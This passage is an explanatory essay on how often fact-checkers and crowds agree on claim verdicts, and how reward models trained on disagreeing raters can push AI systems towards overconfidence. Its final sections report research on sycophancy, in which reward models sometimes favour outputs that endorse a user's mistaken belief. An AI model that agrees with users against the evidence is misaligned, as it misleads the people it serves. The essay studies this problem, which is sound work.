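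The researchers hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers, who spent up to 30 minutes researching each article. For the first 20 articles, the researchers gave them feedback and discussed large disagreements with them. In these discussions, the researchers found reasoned differences of opinion rather than carelessness or misunderstanding. The fact-checkers then assessed the rest without consulting one another. They labelled each article true, misleading, false or "not sure", and scored it on seven scales for qualities such as accuracy and reliability. The researchers averaged the seven scores.

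All three raters chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.38, which by a common rule of thumb is only "fair" agreement.

At first sight, 49.3% is much worse than the 64% to 70% in the studies of organisations, but unanimity among three is harder to reach than agreement between two. Each article gives three pairs of fact-checkers to compare. All three pairs agree on each of the 102 unanimous articles, and one pair agrees on each of the 87 articles with a two-to-one split:

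(3 × 102 + 87) / (3 × 207) = 0.63

Pairs of these individual fact-checkers agreed 63% of the time, almost exactly as often as PolitiFact and the Post did in Lim's study. This suggests that the organisations' disagreements are not mainly due to differences between their scales and published claims. It isn't conclusive, because the freelancers might have agreed more often if they'd had editors to correct them. They also chose each article's central claim themselves, so they may sometimes have judged different claims in the same article.

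The average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.62 across all 207 articles, but it was lower for the 109 political articles (0.56) than for the other 98 (0.69). Four professional journalists who checked the same articles agreed with one another about as well, with an average correlation of 0.67.

The two groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.81, higher than the typical correlation between individuals in either group. If all seven people had shared one underlying opinion of each article and differed only by random error, the expected correlation would be about 0.86. Much of the disagreement between individuals therefore seems to average out. The correlation can't rule out mistakes that all seven made, because those would have raised it.

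### How well a crowd did

Allen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people could do the same job more cheaply. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each to rate 20 of the articles. Participants saw only the headline and opening sentence, and half also saw which site had published the article. They spent an average of 36 seconds on each article.

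The researchers then simulated crowds of different sizes, each with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and compared each crowd's average score with the average of the three fact-checkers. When participants could see the publisher, the correlation was 0.58 for a crowd of eight, not significantly below the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers. For a crowd of 22, it was 0.66. The researchers concluded that a small, politically balanced crowd could perform as well as fact-checkers.

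The comparison favours the crowd, however. Its score was set against an average of three fact-checkers, which is steadier than any single fact-checker's score, while 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with each of the three at 0.62 would have a correlation with their average of about 0.72:

0.62 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.62)) ≈ 0.72

By that standard, the crowd of 22 did not quite match a professional. The result is still impressive for people who did no research, and a crowd of ten cost only about 90 cents an article.

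Individual participants often misjudged headlines. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, and people who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of reflective thinking also agreed with them more. But crowds made up only of such people did not do significantly better than mixed crowds of the same size.

The crowd was also less reliable on articles where the fact-checkers disagreed. The researchers measured how often a crowd of about 26 would score a randomly chosen true article above one that was not true, taking the fact-checkers' most common label as correct. With the publisher shown, the overall figure was 86%. It was 90% to 92% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74% to 78% for the rest. Some of that drop may come from errors in the labels, since a two-to-one majority is less likely to be right than a unanimous verdict.

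Allen and colleagues could not audit how Facebook had chosen the articles and acknowledged that the company might have supplied unusually easy ones. Researchers who had run a separate test of crowds compared the two studies in CSMaP's *A modest ox examining two approaches to testing crowdsourced fact checking* and reported "reasons for caution."

### How easy claims raise the figures

The same data can support a high or a low headline figure, depending on how strictly researchers count.

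| Study | Strict count | Lenient count |
|---|---|---|
| Lim | 64% had the same rating | 92% had the same or a close rating |
| Lee and colleagues | 70% had the same rating | 99.9% had no contradiction after adjustment |
| Markowitz and colleagues | Correlation of 0.45 between ratings | One possible conflict in 64 statements |
| Allen and colleagues | 49% had the same label from all three | 91% had the same label from at least two |

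The choice of claims can matter just as much. Suppose that evaluators agree on 90% of clear claims and 50% of unclear ones. If 90% of the claims in a sample are clear, they will agree on 86% of the sample (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). This falls to 70% if half of the claims are clear, and to 54% if only a tenth are. The rates differ only because the mix of claims does. Someone who saw only the 86% might trust the evaluators with unclear claims, on which they agree only half the time.

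Allen and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the mix of articles in a simulation. A crowd of 26 classified 74.2% of articles correctly when the fact-checkers had disagreed on every article, and 82.6% when they had agreed unanimously on every article.

Fact-checkers' archives contain few true claims, which also raises the agreement expected by chance. If two fact-checkers drew verdicts at random in the worldwide proportions of 76.3% false, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true, they would match 62% of the time (0.763² + 0.194² + 0.043²). Raw agreement of 70% on a three-way scale would therefore be only 8 points above chance in such a sample, although the same figure would mean more on a scale with five or six ratings.

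Correcting for chance helps, but it makes studies with different mixes of claims hard to compare. In *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?*, Yang, Christensen and colleagues (2024) asked three coders whether each fact-check returned by a search engine was relevant to the claim they had searched for. All three gave the same answer for 91% of the results, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.48. Nearly all the results were relevant, so the coders would often have agreed by chance. The two coders who looked for PolitiFact's Trump checks in the Post's database agreed on 93%, only slightly more, but their alpha was 0.80 because their answers were less lopsided. A low kappa or alpha can therefore mean either that the judges are unreliable or that the sample was too lopsided to show their reliability.

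### The ends and the middle of the scale

Fact-checkers agree most often on plain falsehoods. Yang and colleagues searched Google's fact-check search engine for 1,000 claims about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had already found false. They obtained 272 relevant verdicts in English, from at least 25 organisations. About 80% were equivalent to "false" and 12% to "partly false". A further 8% were inconclusive, and one verdict was "true". Some of these verdicts may have come from the same fact-checks used to select the claims, which would inflate the agreement. Even so, outright conflict was very rare, as it was between PolitiFact and the Post on Trump's most extreme statements.

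There is much less evidence about plainly true claims, because fact-checkers publish so few checks of them. Lim found good agreement on obvious truths, but that finding covers only statements by presidential candidates that both organisations had chosen to check.

Agreement is weak in the middle of the scale, perhaps partly because ratings there can vary in both directions. Suppose each fact-checker independently picks the best-fitting rating half the time, goes one step too high a quarter of the time, and goes one step too low a quarter of the time. If the best-fitting rating is in the middle of a five-point scale, two such fact-checkers agree 37.5% of the time. If it is the lowest rating, neither can go any lower, so each picks it three-quarters of the time and they agree 62.5% of the time, even though they are just as unsure.

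This can't easily explain what Markowitz and colleagues found. Their data left out the most favourable ratings, so Half True was at one end of the range, yet the Post's ratings were most scattered there. Fact-checkers seem to find it harder to agree on partly accurate claims, and an average of 64% or 70% over all matching claims overstates how often they agree on such claims.

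## What makes fact-checkers reach different verdicts?

When two fact-checkers rate a claim differently, they usually agree on the basic facts. Often they answer slightly different questions or apply different standards to claims that mislead without being wholly false. Less often, they interpret the evidence differently. The most detailed breakdown comes from Lee and colleagues, who read all 228 pairs of checks in which Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings to apparently matching claims.

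| Cause given by Lee and colleagues | Pairs | Share of the 228 | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 | 43% | Different standards |
| The two checks had a different focus | 59 | 26% | Different questions or different standards |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 | 25% | Different questions |
| Snopes found the claim unproven and PolitiFact found it false | 13 | 6% | Different evidence, or different standards of proof |
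| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 | 0.4% | Different readings of the evidence |

The counts simplify the disagreements, because a pair that differed in both focus and standards counts only once, under whichever theme seemed to fit better. An undergraduate and the study's first author independently decided which pairs concerned the same claim. The undergraduate then noted a reason for each of the 171 remaining differences, and the first author grouped the reasons into four themes and assigned each pair the most relevant one. The other researchers reviewed the results and settled conflicts by discussion.

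The largest group of disagreements is the least interesting, because it comes from differences in rating labels. If a genuine photograph circulates with a false caption, Snopes might rate it Miscaptioned while PolitiFact, which has no such label, might rate it False, even if their articles give the same explanation. The three claims that Lee and colleagues describe in detail illustrate the other groups.

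### A pay rise, a vaccine and a quotation

In March 2022, social media posts claimed that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. A spending bill had increased their office budgets by 21%, but those budgets pay for staff and other official expenses. Members' salaries had not changed since 2009. Curet (2022), in *Claim is false that members of Congress got a pay raise*, rated the claim False for PolitiFact. Snopes' *Did Congress ‘Give Itself a 21% Raise’ in 2022?* rated it Mostly False, because members had voted to increase their operating budgets by that much. The News Literacy Project's *No, Congress didn’t vote to give itself a 21% pay raise* labeled it "misleading".

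All three organisations knew that budgets had risen and salaries had not. They disagreed about whether the claim deserved any credit for a real 21% increase in budgets rather than salaries. Lee and colleagues classify this pair of verdicts as a difference in focus, but it fits at least as well as a difference in standards, since both fact-checkers looked at both facts.

Lee and colleagues also swap the two ratings and attribute Snopes's reasoning for its milder verdict to PolitiFact. The error doesn't affect their totals, but anyone who compiled a dataset from their account would record the wrong reference label for both organisations, and could notice only by going back to the articles.

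The second claim was that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes rated it Unproven on 9 April 2021. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False, in an article that cited the Snopes check. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, which is right if evidence against the claim came out during those three days. But PolitiFact could also have reached False with exactly the evidence Snopes had, because it has no Unproven rating and puts the burden of proof on the speaker. A fact-checker that has no rating for the state of the evidence, such as Unproven, must either rate whether the event happened or publish no rating.

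Lee and colleagues found just one outright contradiction, over a quotation attributed to Ben Carson, Donald Trump's former housing secretary. In a 2014 column on immigration, Carson wrote that "anyone caught involved in voter fraud" should face immediate deportation and lose their citizenship. Images and posts later quoted him as saying that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship, although illegal immigrants are not U.S. citizens.

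Snopes rated this Mostly True. It argued that the context clearly showed "anyone" meant illegal immigrants, and treated the circulating quotation as a slight paraphrase. O'Rourke (2019), in *It's not clear Ben Carson suggested illegal immigrants should be stripped*, read the same passage and rated it Mostly False for PolitiFact. O'Rourke thought Carson could have meant naturalised citizens, Americans in general or undocumented immigrants. PolitiFact asked Carson's department which he meant and got no answer. O'Rourke also objected that the post put quotation marks around words Carson apparently never wrote.

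Lee and colleagues mention only the first of these objections in their explanation. The second matters because Snopes checked whether Carson had said *that* illegal immigrants should lose their citizenship, while PolitiFact checked a direct quotation. A made-up quotation can convey someone's view accurately, so a single fact-checker could reasonably accept the first claim and reject the second. The one acknowledged contradiction therefore arose partly because the organisations checked different claims, but they also disagreed about the evidence, specifically what "anyone" meant in a paragraph available to both.

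### Are these differences minor?

Lee and colleagues describe most of the differences as minor, and they are minor for someone who reads both articles. The two checks on congressional pay, for example, give the same facts. But someone who saw only the ratings, "False" and "Mostly False", would not know that the fact-checkers differed only over office budgets.

Labels sometimes get separated from the articles they were given to. In November 2017, Google began showing fact-checks beside search results for certain news publishers, in a feature called "reviewed claims". In *'Highly Partisan' and 'Blatantly Wrong'*, Lurie and Mustafaraj report finding 221 fact-checks attached to 59 publishers in January 2018. Of these, 128 (58%) neither named nor linked to the publisher Google had attached them to. They concluded that software had matched the checks to similar articles. Publishers complained,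 and Google soon withdrew the feature, blaming bugs.

In one case, Google attached a Washington Post fact-check to a story in the Daily Caller, a conservative news site. The Post had rated the claim that the lawyers on Robert Mueller's investigation of Trump and Russia were all Hillary Clinton supporters. The Daily Caller's story did not make that claim. It reported that Mueller had hired a Clinton donor, listed several team members who had given money to Democratic campaigns, and quoted the Republican politician Newt Gingrich questioning the investigation's independence. The Post's rating did not apply to that story, but its article was still relevant because it explained why such donations did not show bias.

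Research databases simplify verdicts too. CIMPLE Explorer, developed at the research institute EURECOM, records the Snopes verdict on the pay rise as "not credible", omitting the partial credit that separated Snopes from PolitiFact. It records the Carson claim as "mostly credible" without showing that this rating depends on how Snopes interpreted one word. Altuncu and colleagues describe training datasets that simplify verdicts further. One maps the ratings of eight fact-checkers to true, false and partially true or false, and another reduces those of 14 organisations to real and fake.

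Merging neighbouring labels, such as False and Mostly False, resolves few of the disagreements because most are between labels that are further apart. In Lee and colleagues' data, 193 of 228 pairs of verdicts still conflicted after merging. The fact-checkers had assessed different claims in 57 of the 228 pairs, but even if all 57 were among the 193, 136 of the 171 pairs about the same claim (80%) would still have conflicting labels.

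How much a disagreement matters depends on its cause. Differences in vocabulary are fairly harmless, because a developer can decide in advance to count both Satire and Miscaptioned as false in training. When fact-checkers rate claims that differ in a key detail, their verdicts may both be right, so different verdicts do not show that the fact-checkers disagree. But a dataset that treats the claims as one will contain a contradiction that no fact-checker made. Differences in focus or in standards for misleading claims are harder to dismiss, because the label depends on which part of the claim the fact-checker considered most important and does not record that choice. A system could satisfy both Snopes and PolitiFact by explaining that salaries stayed the same while office budgets rose, but if it must answer with a label, it can match only one of them.

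### Vague wording and mixed evidence

Politicians often speak loosely, sometimes on purpose. According to Lee and colleagues, Lim's study of PolitiFact and the Post found that disagreement was common "particularly when politicians use ambiguous language". A fact-checker has to turn a vague statement into something precise enough to check, and two fact-checkers may do this differently without either making a mistake.

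The same thing happens with claims that have little to do with politics. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of AmbiFC, a dataset of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The researchers started with yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine and paid online workers to rewrite them as statements. In a sample of 500, 27% concerned laws and expected behaviour and 23% concerned films. Other workers then read sections of a relevant Wikipedia article and decided whether each section supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. The researchers told them not to use outside sources or their own knowledge.

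Although the workers judged identical text, their agreement was low (Fleiss's kappa of 0.36). It was higher for the introductions to articles (0.52), where the relevant information was easier to find. Most disagreements were about whether a passage settled the question. In 20,366 sections some workers chose "supported" and others "neutral", and in 10,778 they split between "refuted" and "neutral". Workers contradicted one another in 6,248 sections, where some chose "supported" and others "refuted".

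Carelessness probably explains only part of this. The researchers reviewed about 12,500 tasks by hand and found that workers had broken the guidelines in 3.2% of them, not counting honest differences of opinion. But the median worker spent 23 seconds on a paragraph, far less than a fact-checker would. The low kappa therefore shows that shared evidence does not guarantee agreement, but it is weak evidence of how often professionals would disagree over the same passages.

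Fifteen percent of the claims were supported by one section and refuted by another, even after the researchers had settled on one label for each section. This typically happened when the answer depended on place or time. For example, "the legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom but false in the United States. Two people who each read a different section could reach opposite verdicts with equally good reason, and naming the country in the claim would settle the dispute.

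Some sections also contained conflicting evidence. Of the sections that refuted a claim overall, 23% contained at least one sentence that supported it, so a worker who relied on that sentence alone would have reached the wrong verdict. More careful reading would help avoid this mistake, but clearer wording would not.

The published labels contain less of this disagreement than the workers expressed. Thorne and colleagues chose a single label using software that estimates each worker's reliability, and discarded the 5% of annotations with the most uncertain results. Many other datasets never include ambiguous claims. According to Altuncu and colleagues, later work by Glockner and colleagues showed that most datasets concentrate on claims that the evidence clearly supports or refutes.

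### Ratings as editorial decisions

Even when a claim is clear and the evidence is complete, someone has to choose the rating. Poynter calls this "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and suggests that editors' standards may shift gradually, as those of Supreme Court justices do. If so, a fact-checker could disagree with its own earlier verdicts even if its published definitions stayed the same.

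Individual writers may also have different habits. Lee and colleagues found that some Snopes writers gave an unusually large share of ratings at the ends of the scale, while another often chose Mixture. They took this as a sign of varied expertise, but it could also mean that some writers are stricter or that they cover different kinds of story. To tell which, several writers would have to rate the same claims. At both Snopes and PolitiFact, the most prolific writer produced over 20% of the articles, so one person's habits could look like a difference between organisations. PolitiFact's panels of editors should reduce this effect.

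Fact-checkers may also reach different verdicts simply because one grades more harshly than another, a possibility Markowitz and colleagues raise. If the Post always rated claims one step more harshly than PolitiFact, a developer could easily correct for this by moving all the Post's ratings up one step. But a constant gap would leave the two sets of ratings almost perfectly correlated, and Markowitz and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.45 for Trump's statements. The Post may have been harsher on average, but its strictness relative to PolitiFact's must have varied from one statement to the next.

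### Does every claim have one right answer?

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) challenge an assumption behind the explanations so far, that most claims have a correct verdict which fact-checkers could find with enough care. They object that fact-checkers treat statements containing several facts as if they contained one, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They attribute these habits to a naive belief that political facts are unambiguous and not open to debate. A fact-checker who holds that belief will see a politician's different interpretation as a lie.

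In 2013 Scott Walker, then governor of Wisconsin, said that the policies of his predecessor, Jim Doyle, had caused the state to lose 133,000 jobs. According to the American Press Institute, PolitiFact called the claim "numerically true" but rated it Mostly False. The job losses are on record, but to determine whether Doyle's policies caused them, economists would have to estimate how many jobs the state would have lost under someone else. PolitiFact's single rating had to cover both the number and the cause, and a fact-checker who gave the number more weight could have defended a more favorable rating.

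Claims about causes are hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. PolitiFact rated Trump's claim "I've stopped six wars" Mostly False. A commentary from AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank, called that verdict "simply a difference of opinion on the evidence", since nobody can say definitively whether the wars would have continued without Trump. It recommended that fact-checkers stick to claims they can test objectively, such as the size of the federal budget surplus.

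Fact-checkers can judge how well today's evidence supports a prediction or causal claim without knowing how things would turn out. If every serious study finds that a policy had little effect on employment, a politician who blames it for 133,000 lost jobs deserves a poor rating. But the rating then measures how well the evidence supports a claim, and a well-supported claim can still be false, so recording the rating in a dataset as the claim's truth changes its meaning.

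In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) accuses Uscinski and Butler of generalising from a few anecdotes, many of them from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also presents a study in which fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts, and argues that they have an important role as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

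Uscinski (2015) replies in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that agreement between fact-checkers does not show that they are accurate, because shared political bias could explain it just as easily as shared access to the truth. Uscinski adds that Amazeen ignores the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about contested causes.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of claims. Amazeen's defence concerns plain deception. Fact-checkers can settle a claim like the one about the pay rise, because salaries are a matter of record. Uscinski and Butler's criticism is much stronger for the Sanders claim about Medicare for All, which predicted ten years of spending under a law that Congress had not passed. High agreement on claims that can be checked against records gives little reassurance about predictions like this one.

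### What agreement can prove

Uscinski is right that consistency among fact-checkers cannot establish accuracy by itself. It is weaker evidence of accuracy if they would make the same mistakes.

Suppose every claim is either true or false, and two fact-checkers are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of claims and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68%, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68).

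Now suppose they rely on the same source for half of the claims, so they are right or wrong together on those. They then agree on 84% of claims, but when they agree, they are right only 86% of the time (0.72 / 0.84). If they always rely on the same source, they agree on everything and are right 80% of the time, the same as either would be alone. Sharing sources therefore raises agreement while making a second opinion less useful.

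Amazeen's evidence that fact-checkers reach consistent verdicts therefore needs evidence that they reach them independently. Several fact-checkers who call the same experts or read each other's articles, as PolitiFact did in the DMX case, provide less confirmation than the same number working independently. Agreement between fact-checkers with different politics and different sources would be more convincing.

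Uscinski goes too far in treating bias as an equally good explanation for all agreement between fact-checkers. Snopes and PolitiFact both concluded that congressional salaries had not risen, and we don't need shared political bias to explain that, since anyone can look the salaries up. Bias is a more plausible explanation for agreement about causes and predictions, where no record exists to correct a shared assumption. Even if researchers found high agreement on those questions, it would be weak evidence of accuracy.

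### What would bring verdicts together

Clearer wording would remove some disagreements completely. The 57 pairs that differed in a key detail would have disappeared if the researchers had matched only claims with the same details, and many of AmbiFC's conflicts would disappear if each claim named a place and a date. Developers who write questions for human raters can add such details, an advantage over fact-checkers, who have to judge what a politician actually said. Clearer wording doesn't help when only the speaker knows what the claim meant. Carson could have settled the meaning of "anyone" in one sentence, but did not reply.

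A common set of labels would remove most of the 98 differences that came from the rating systems, and more evidence would remove those of the 13 attributed to timing that were really caused by it. Even if both remedies worked perfectly, 60 of the 692 same-claim pairs left after the manual check, or about 9%, would still disagree. More precise claims would resolve some of these. Others would persist because the fact-checkers already know everything relevant and disagree about how much it matters, such as whether a 21% rise in congressional office budgets makes a claim about salaries slightly less false.

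A written rule could decide such cases. Fact-checkers might agree, for instance, to rate a claim False whenever it attaches a correct number to the wrong thing. Their ratings would then match more often, but only because they had adopted a convention, and a rule requiring a different verdict would have made their ratings equally consistent.

Predictions and claims about causes would remain contested for another reason. Some predictions can eventually be checked, but only if the conditions they depend on come about. Unless Congress passes Sanders's plan, nobody will be able to compare its actual cost with either of the study's scenarios. Even if it does pass, calculating its savings will require estimating what Americans would have spent without it.

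## What does an AI system learn from raters who disagree?

When raters disagree about a claim, standard training favours the answer that more of them chose. The reward can be the same size whether the raters formed two confident camps or were all slightly unsure, and it doesn't indicate which answer is true. If prompts reveal what users believe, training can also teach an AI system to agree with users on both sides.

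### From comparisons to a reward

In training from human feedback, the reward model turns raters' choices between outputs into a number for each output. Most developers base it on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that the probability p of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

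Rearranging the formula gives the gap that matches any share of raters:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If half the raters prefer A, the reward gap is 0. It is 0.41 if 60% prefer A, 2.20 if 90% do, and 4.60 if 99% do. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as "logistic regression on reward differences". Because only the differences matter, adding 10 to every reward would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so no point on the scale stands for "true".

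The developer then trains the AI system to score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard idealised result that training multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward.

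### A firm split looks like mild doubt

Suppose raters compare two answers, "true" and "false", to a question about a contested claim. Sixty percent firmly believe the claim is true and always choose "true", while the other 40% firmly believe it is false and always choose "false". The fitted gap between the two answers is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41.

Suppose instead that no rater is firm, and each would choose "true" six times out of ten. The share choosing "true" is again 60%, so the gap is again 0.41. Because the reward model receives the same data in both cases, its scores cannot show whether the raters were firm.

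Asking the same people twice would separate the two cases. Firm raters would always repeat their first answer, while doubtful ones, if they chose afresh each time, would repeat it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But developers usually pool the answers and train the reward model on them without identifying the raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying different types of rater requires rankings of three or more outputs rather than choices between two.

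"Probably true" would be a fair summary if most raters have mild doubts about a claim. But if raters split into two camps that are each certain, they may be relying on different evidence or reading the claim differently, and a useful answer would explain how they differ.

Training can also make the system more confident than its raters. If it starts out giving the two answers equally often, a gap of 0.41 raises the share of "true" to 60% when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is standard to reduce several raters' choices to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. A three-to-two split then gets the same label as a unanimous verdict, so the label no longer shows that the gap was small.

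### What more raters can fix

Adding raters cancels out random errors. If a claim is true and each of 101 raters independently gets it right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the claim is false and 60% of the population firmly believe it, a random sample of 101 raters will have a majority for the wrong answer about 98% of the time. In both cases, adding raters brings the estimated gap closer to 0.41, but this only improves the estimate of what this population chooses.

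The result therefore depends on who the raters are. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another believe a claim. If 60% of the raters come from the first group, the pool will favour "true" by 60 to 40. If only 30% do, "true" gets 45% and the log-odds gap becomes −0.20, so the AI system learns the opposite answer although the evidence hasn't changed. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues showing that the demographic make-up of the rater pool, and the way developers handle disagreement, can change a trained model's behaviour.

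*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and −1 point to each of the other 80%. Including it has an average benefit of 1.2 points, but 80% of raters prefer the answer without it, so a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their choices would score that answer 1.39 higher.

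On a factual question, a few raters may have read the study behind a claim while the rest are guessing. The AI system doesn't see this hidden context, and every choice counts the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method given only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited data. Such a method also couldn't recover the quality of each rater's evidence, because a well-founded choice looks identical to a guess.

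They also prove that standard fitting ranks outputs by their average win rate against the alternatives, a voting rule called Borda count. This affects whether training favours a careful explanation over a flat verdict. Suppose raters compare "true", "false" and an explanation of the evidence on both sides. 60% believe the claim and rank "true" first and "false" last, the other 40% do the reverse, and everyone ranks the explanation second. If raters compare every pair equally often, "true" wins 60% of its comparisons, the explanation 50% and "false" 40%. Training therefore favours "true", although 40% of raters rank it last and none rank the explanation last.

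The explanation would rank highest overall if slightly more than a sixth of the believers ranked it first. Instructing raters to value a fair account of the evidence could easily produce that result, so the developer's guidelines may matter more than the raters' beliefs.

### Agreeing with whoever asks

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. Raters who disagree can cause it even if none of them wants flattery. Suppose the raters in the 60/40 example write their own prompts and choose the answer that matches their belief 90% of the time. If a prompt doesn't reveal its writer's opinion, "true" wins 58% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), for a reward gap of 0.32. If it shows that the writer believes the claim, "true" wins 90% and the gap is 2.20. If it shows that the writer disbelieves the claim, "false" wins by the same margin. The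 reward for agreeing with the user is about seven times the reward for saying "true" to someone whose opinion is unknown.

Shapira and colleagues call this mechanism self-agreement. They conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also rates the outputs, but they did not test this. Raters may also choose an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, regardless of their own beliefs. The mathematical analysis covers both causes and shows that, when the developer optimizes only weakly for reward, sycophancy rises if outputs that agree with the user receive more reward on average than outputs that correct the user. This can be true of prompts from both sides of an issue, so collecting equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing prompts does not protect against sycophancy.

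Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions with known answers. They added a user's mistaken belief to each question and generated 64 outputs that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing outputs received the higher average reward. Generating more outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more common on these prompts and rarer on the others.

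The reward models favoured correcting the user over agreeing on most prompts. The experiment doesn't show how much of the bias towards agreement came from disagreement among raters. The bias may affect contested claims more than these questions, because the predicted shift depends on how much the system's answers already vary. With the same difference in exponentially weighted rewards and the same rescaling, a system that agrees with the user half the time would shift about 25 times as far as one that agrees 1% of the time.

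A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an output endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. But to apply it, the developer has to know which users' beliefs are false, and raters disagree about that when a claim is contested.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the problem comes from asking people which output they prefer. More of the same data would not remove the bias, since Shapira and colleagues find it even when they assume unlimited comparisons. But collecting data differently, such as by having one person write the prompt and another rate the outputs, could reduce the bias.

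Chatbots give people somewhat different political answers depending on their party. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 American ChatGPT users just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Each user asked the same questions with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations both on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

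This effect is small, and the audit can't show that human feedback caused it. Tailoring an answer to a user's interests could also change its emphasis. But a difference in emphasis is hard to catch by checking facts, as the two ratings of Sanders's Medicare for All claim showed.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Zhang and colleagues obtained individual raters' choices for two datasets previously published with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of outputs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the outputs in each of about 12,000 pairs. After setting aside pairs on which raters expressed only ties or slight preferences, the researchers found that raters disagreed about which output was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

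Most of this disagreement had little to do with facts. When the researchers examined samples by hand, the most common cause was differing views on how long an answer should be, which contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Errors in the outputs contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. The overall rates are therefore a poor measure of how often raters would disagree over a factual claim, but the disagreements can still be used to test how reward models handle split ratings.

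If a reward model captured disagreement, the gap between its scores for a pair of responses would be smaller when raters were divided over them. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model would rank a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than one on which raters largely agreed. Guessing would score 0.5, and standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority vote didn't help. In theory, a 60/40 split produces a small gap if the model is trained on many choices about the same pair. In practice, it is trained on a few choices about each pair and has to generalise from other pairs.

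The researchers then trained models to predict a range of rewards for each output. One version predicted an average and a spread, and scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another predicted how raters would distribute their scores from 1 to 5, and scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The average-and-spread model predicted individual choices about as well as the standard model. This is progress, but a model that scores 0.65 still ranks the two pairs in the wrong order about a third of the time.

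Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier tested a similar method on a dataset that mixed two sets of instructions. Raters chose the more helpful output in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The outputs themselves explained an estimated 89% of the variation in rewards for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the model had picked up a conflict between the two sets of instructions, even though nobody had labelled it.

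They also used the spread to make the reward cautious, scoring each output near the bottom of its predicted range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this reduced how often one version of their model preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. On contested claims, cautious scoring would favour answers that no group strongly rejects, such as an explanation of both scenarios in the Medicare study. But it would also penalise a true answer that a misinformed minority firmly rejects.

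A predicted spread can have the same ambiguity as the original 60/40 example. In a common version of these models, the first output wins about 60% of comparisons whether its average reward is 0.25 higher and the standard deviation of the difference in rewards is 1, or its average reward is 1 higher and the standard deviation is 4. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this by adding rough labels of each output's quality, which fix the scale. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time raters take to choose, on the theory that people with a strong preference decide faster.

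Another approach records who made each choice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few shared reward functions and represents each rater as a weighted mixture of them. The method can estimate a new rater's mixture from only a few comparisons. This could give people what they want when they disagree about length or tone, but fitting a separate reward to each user's factual beliefs would build sycophancy into the system.

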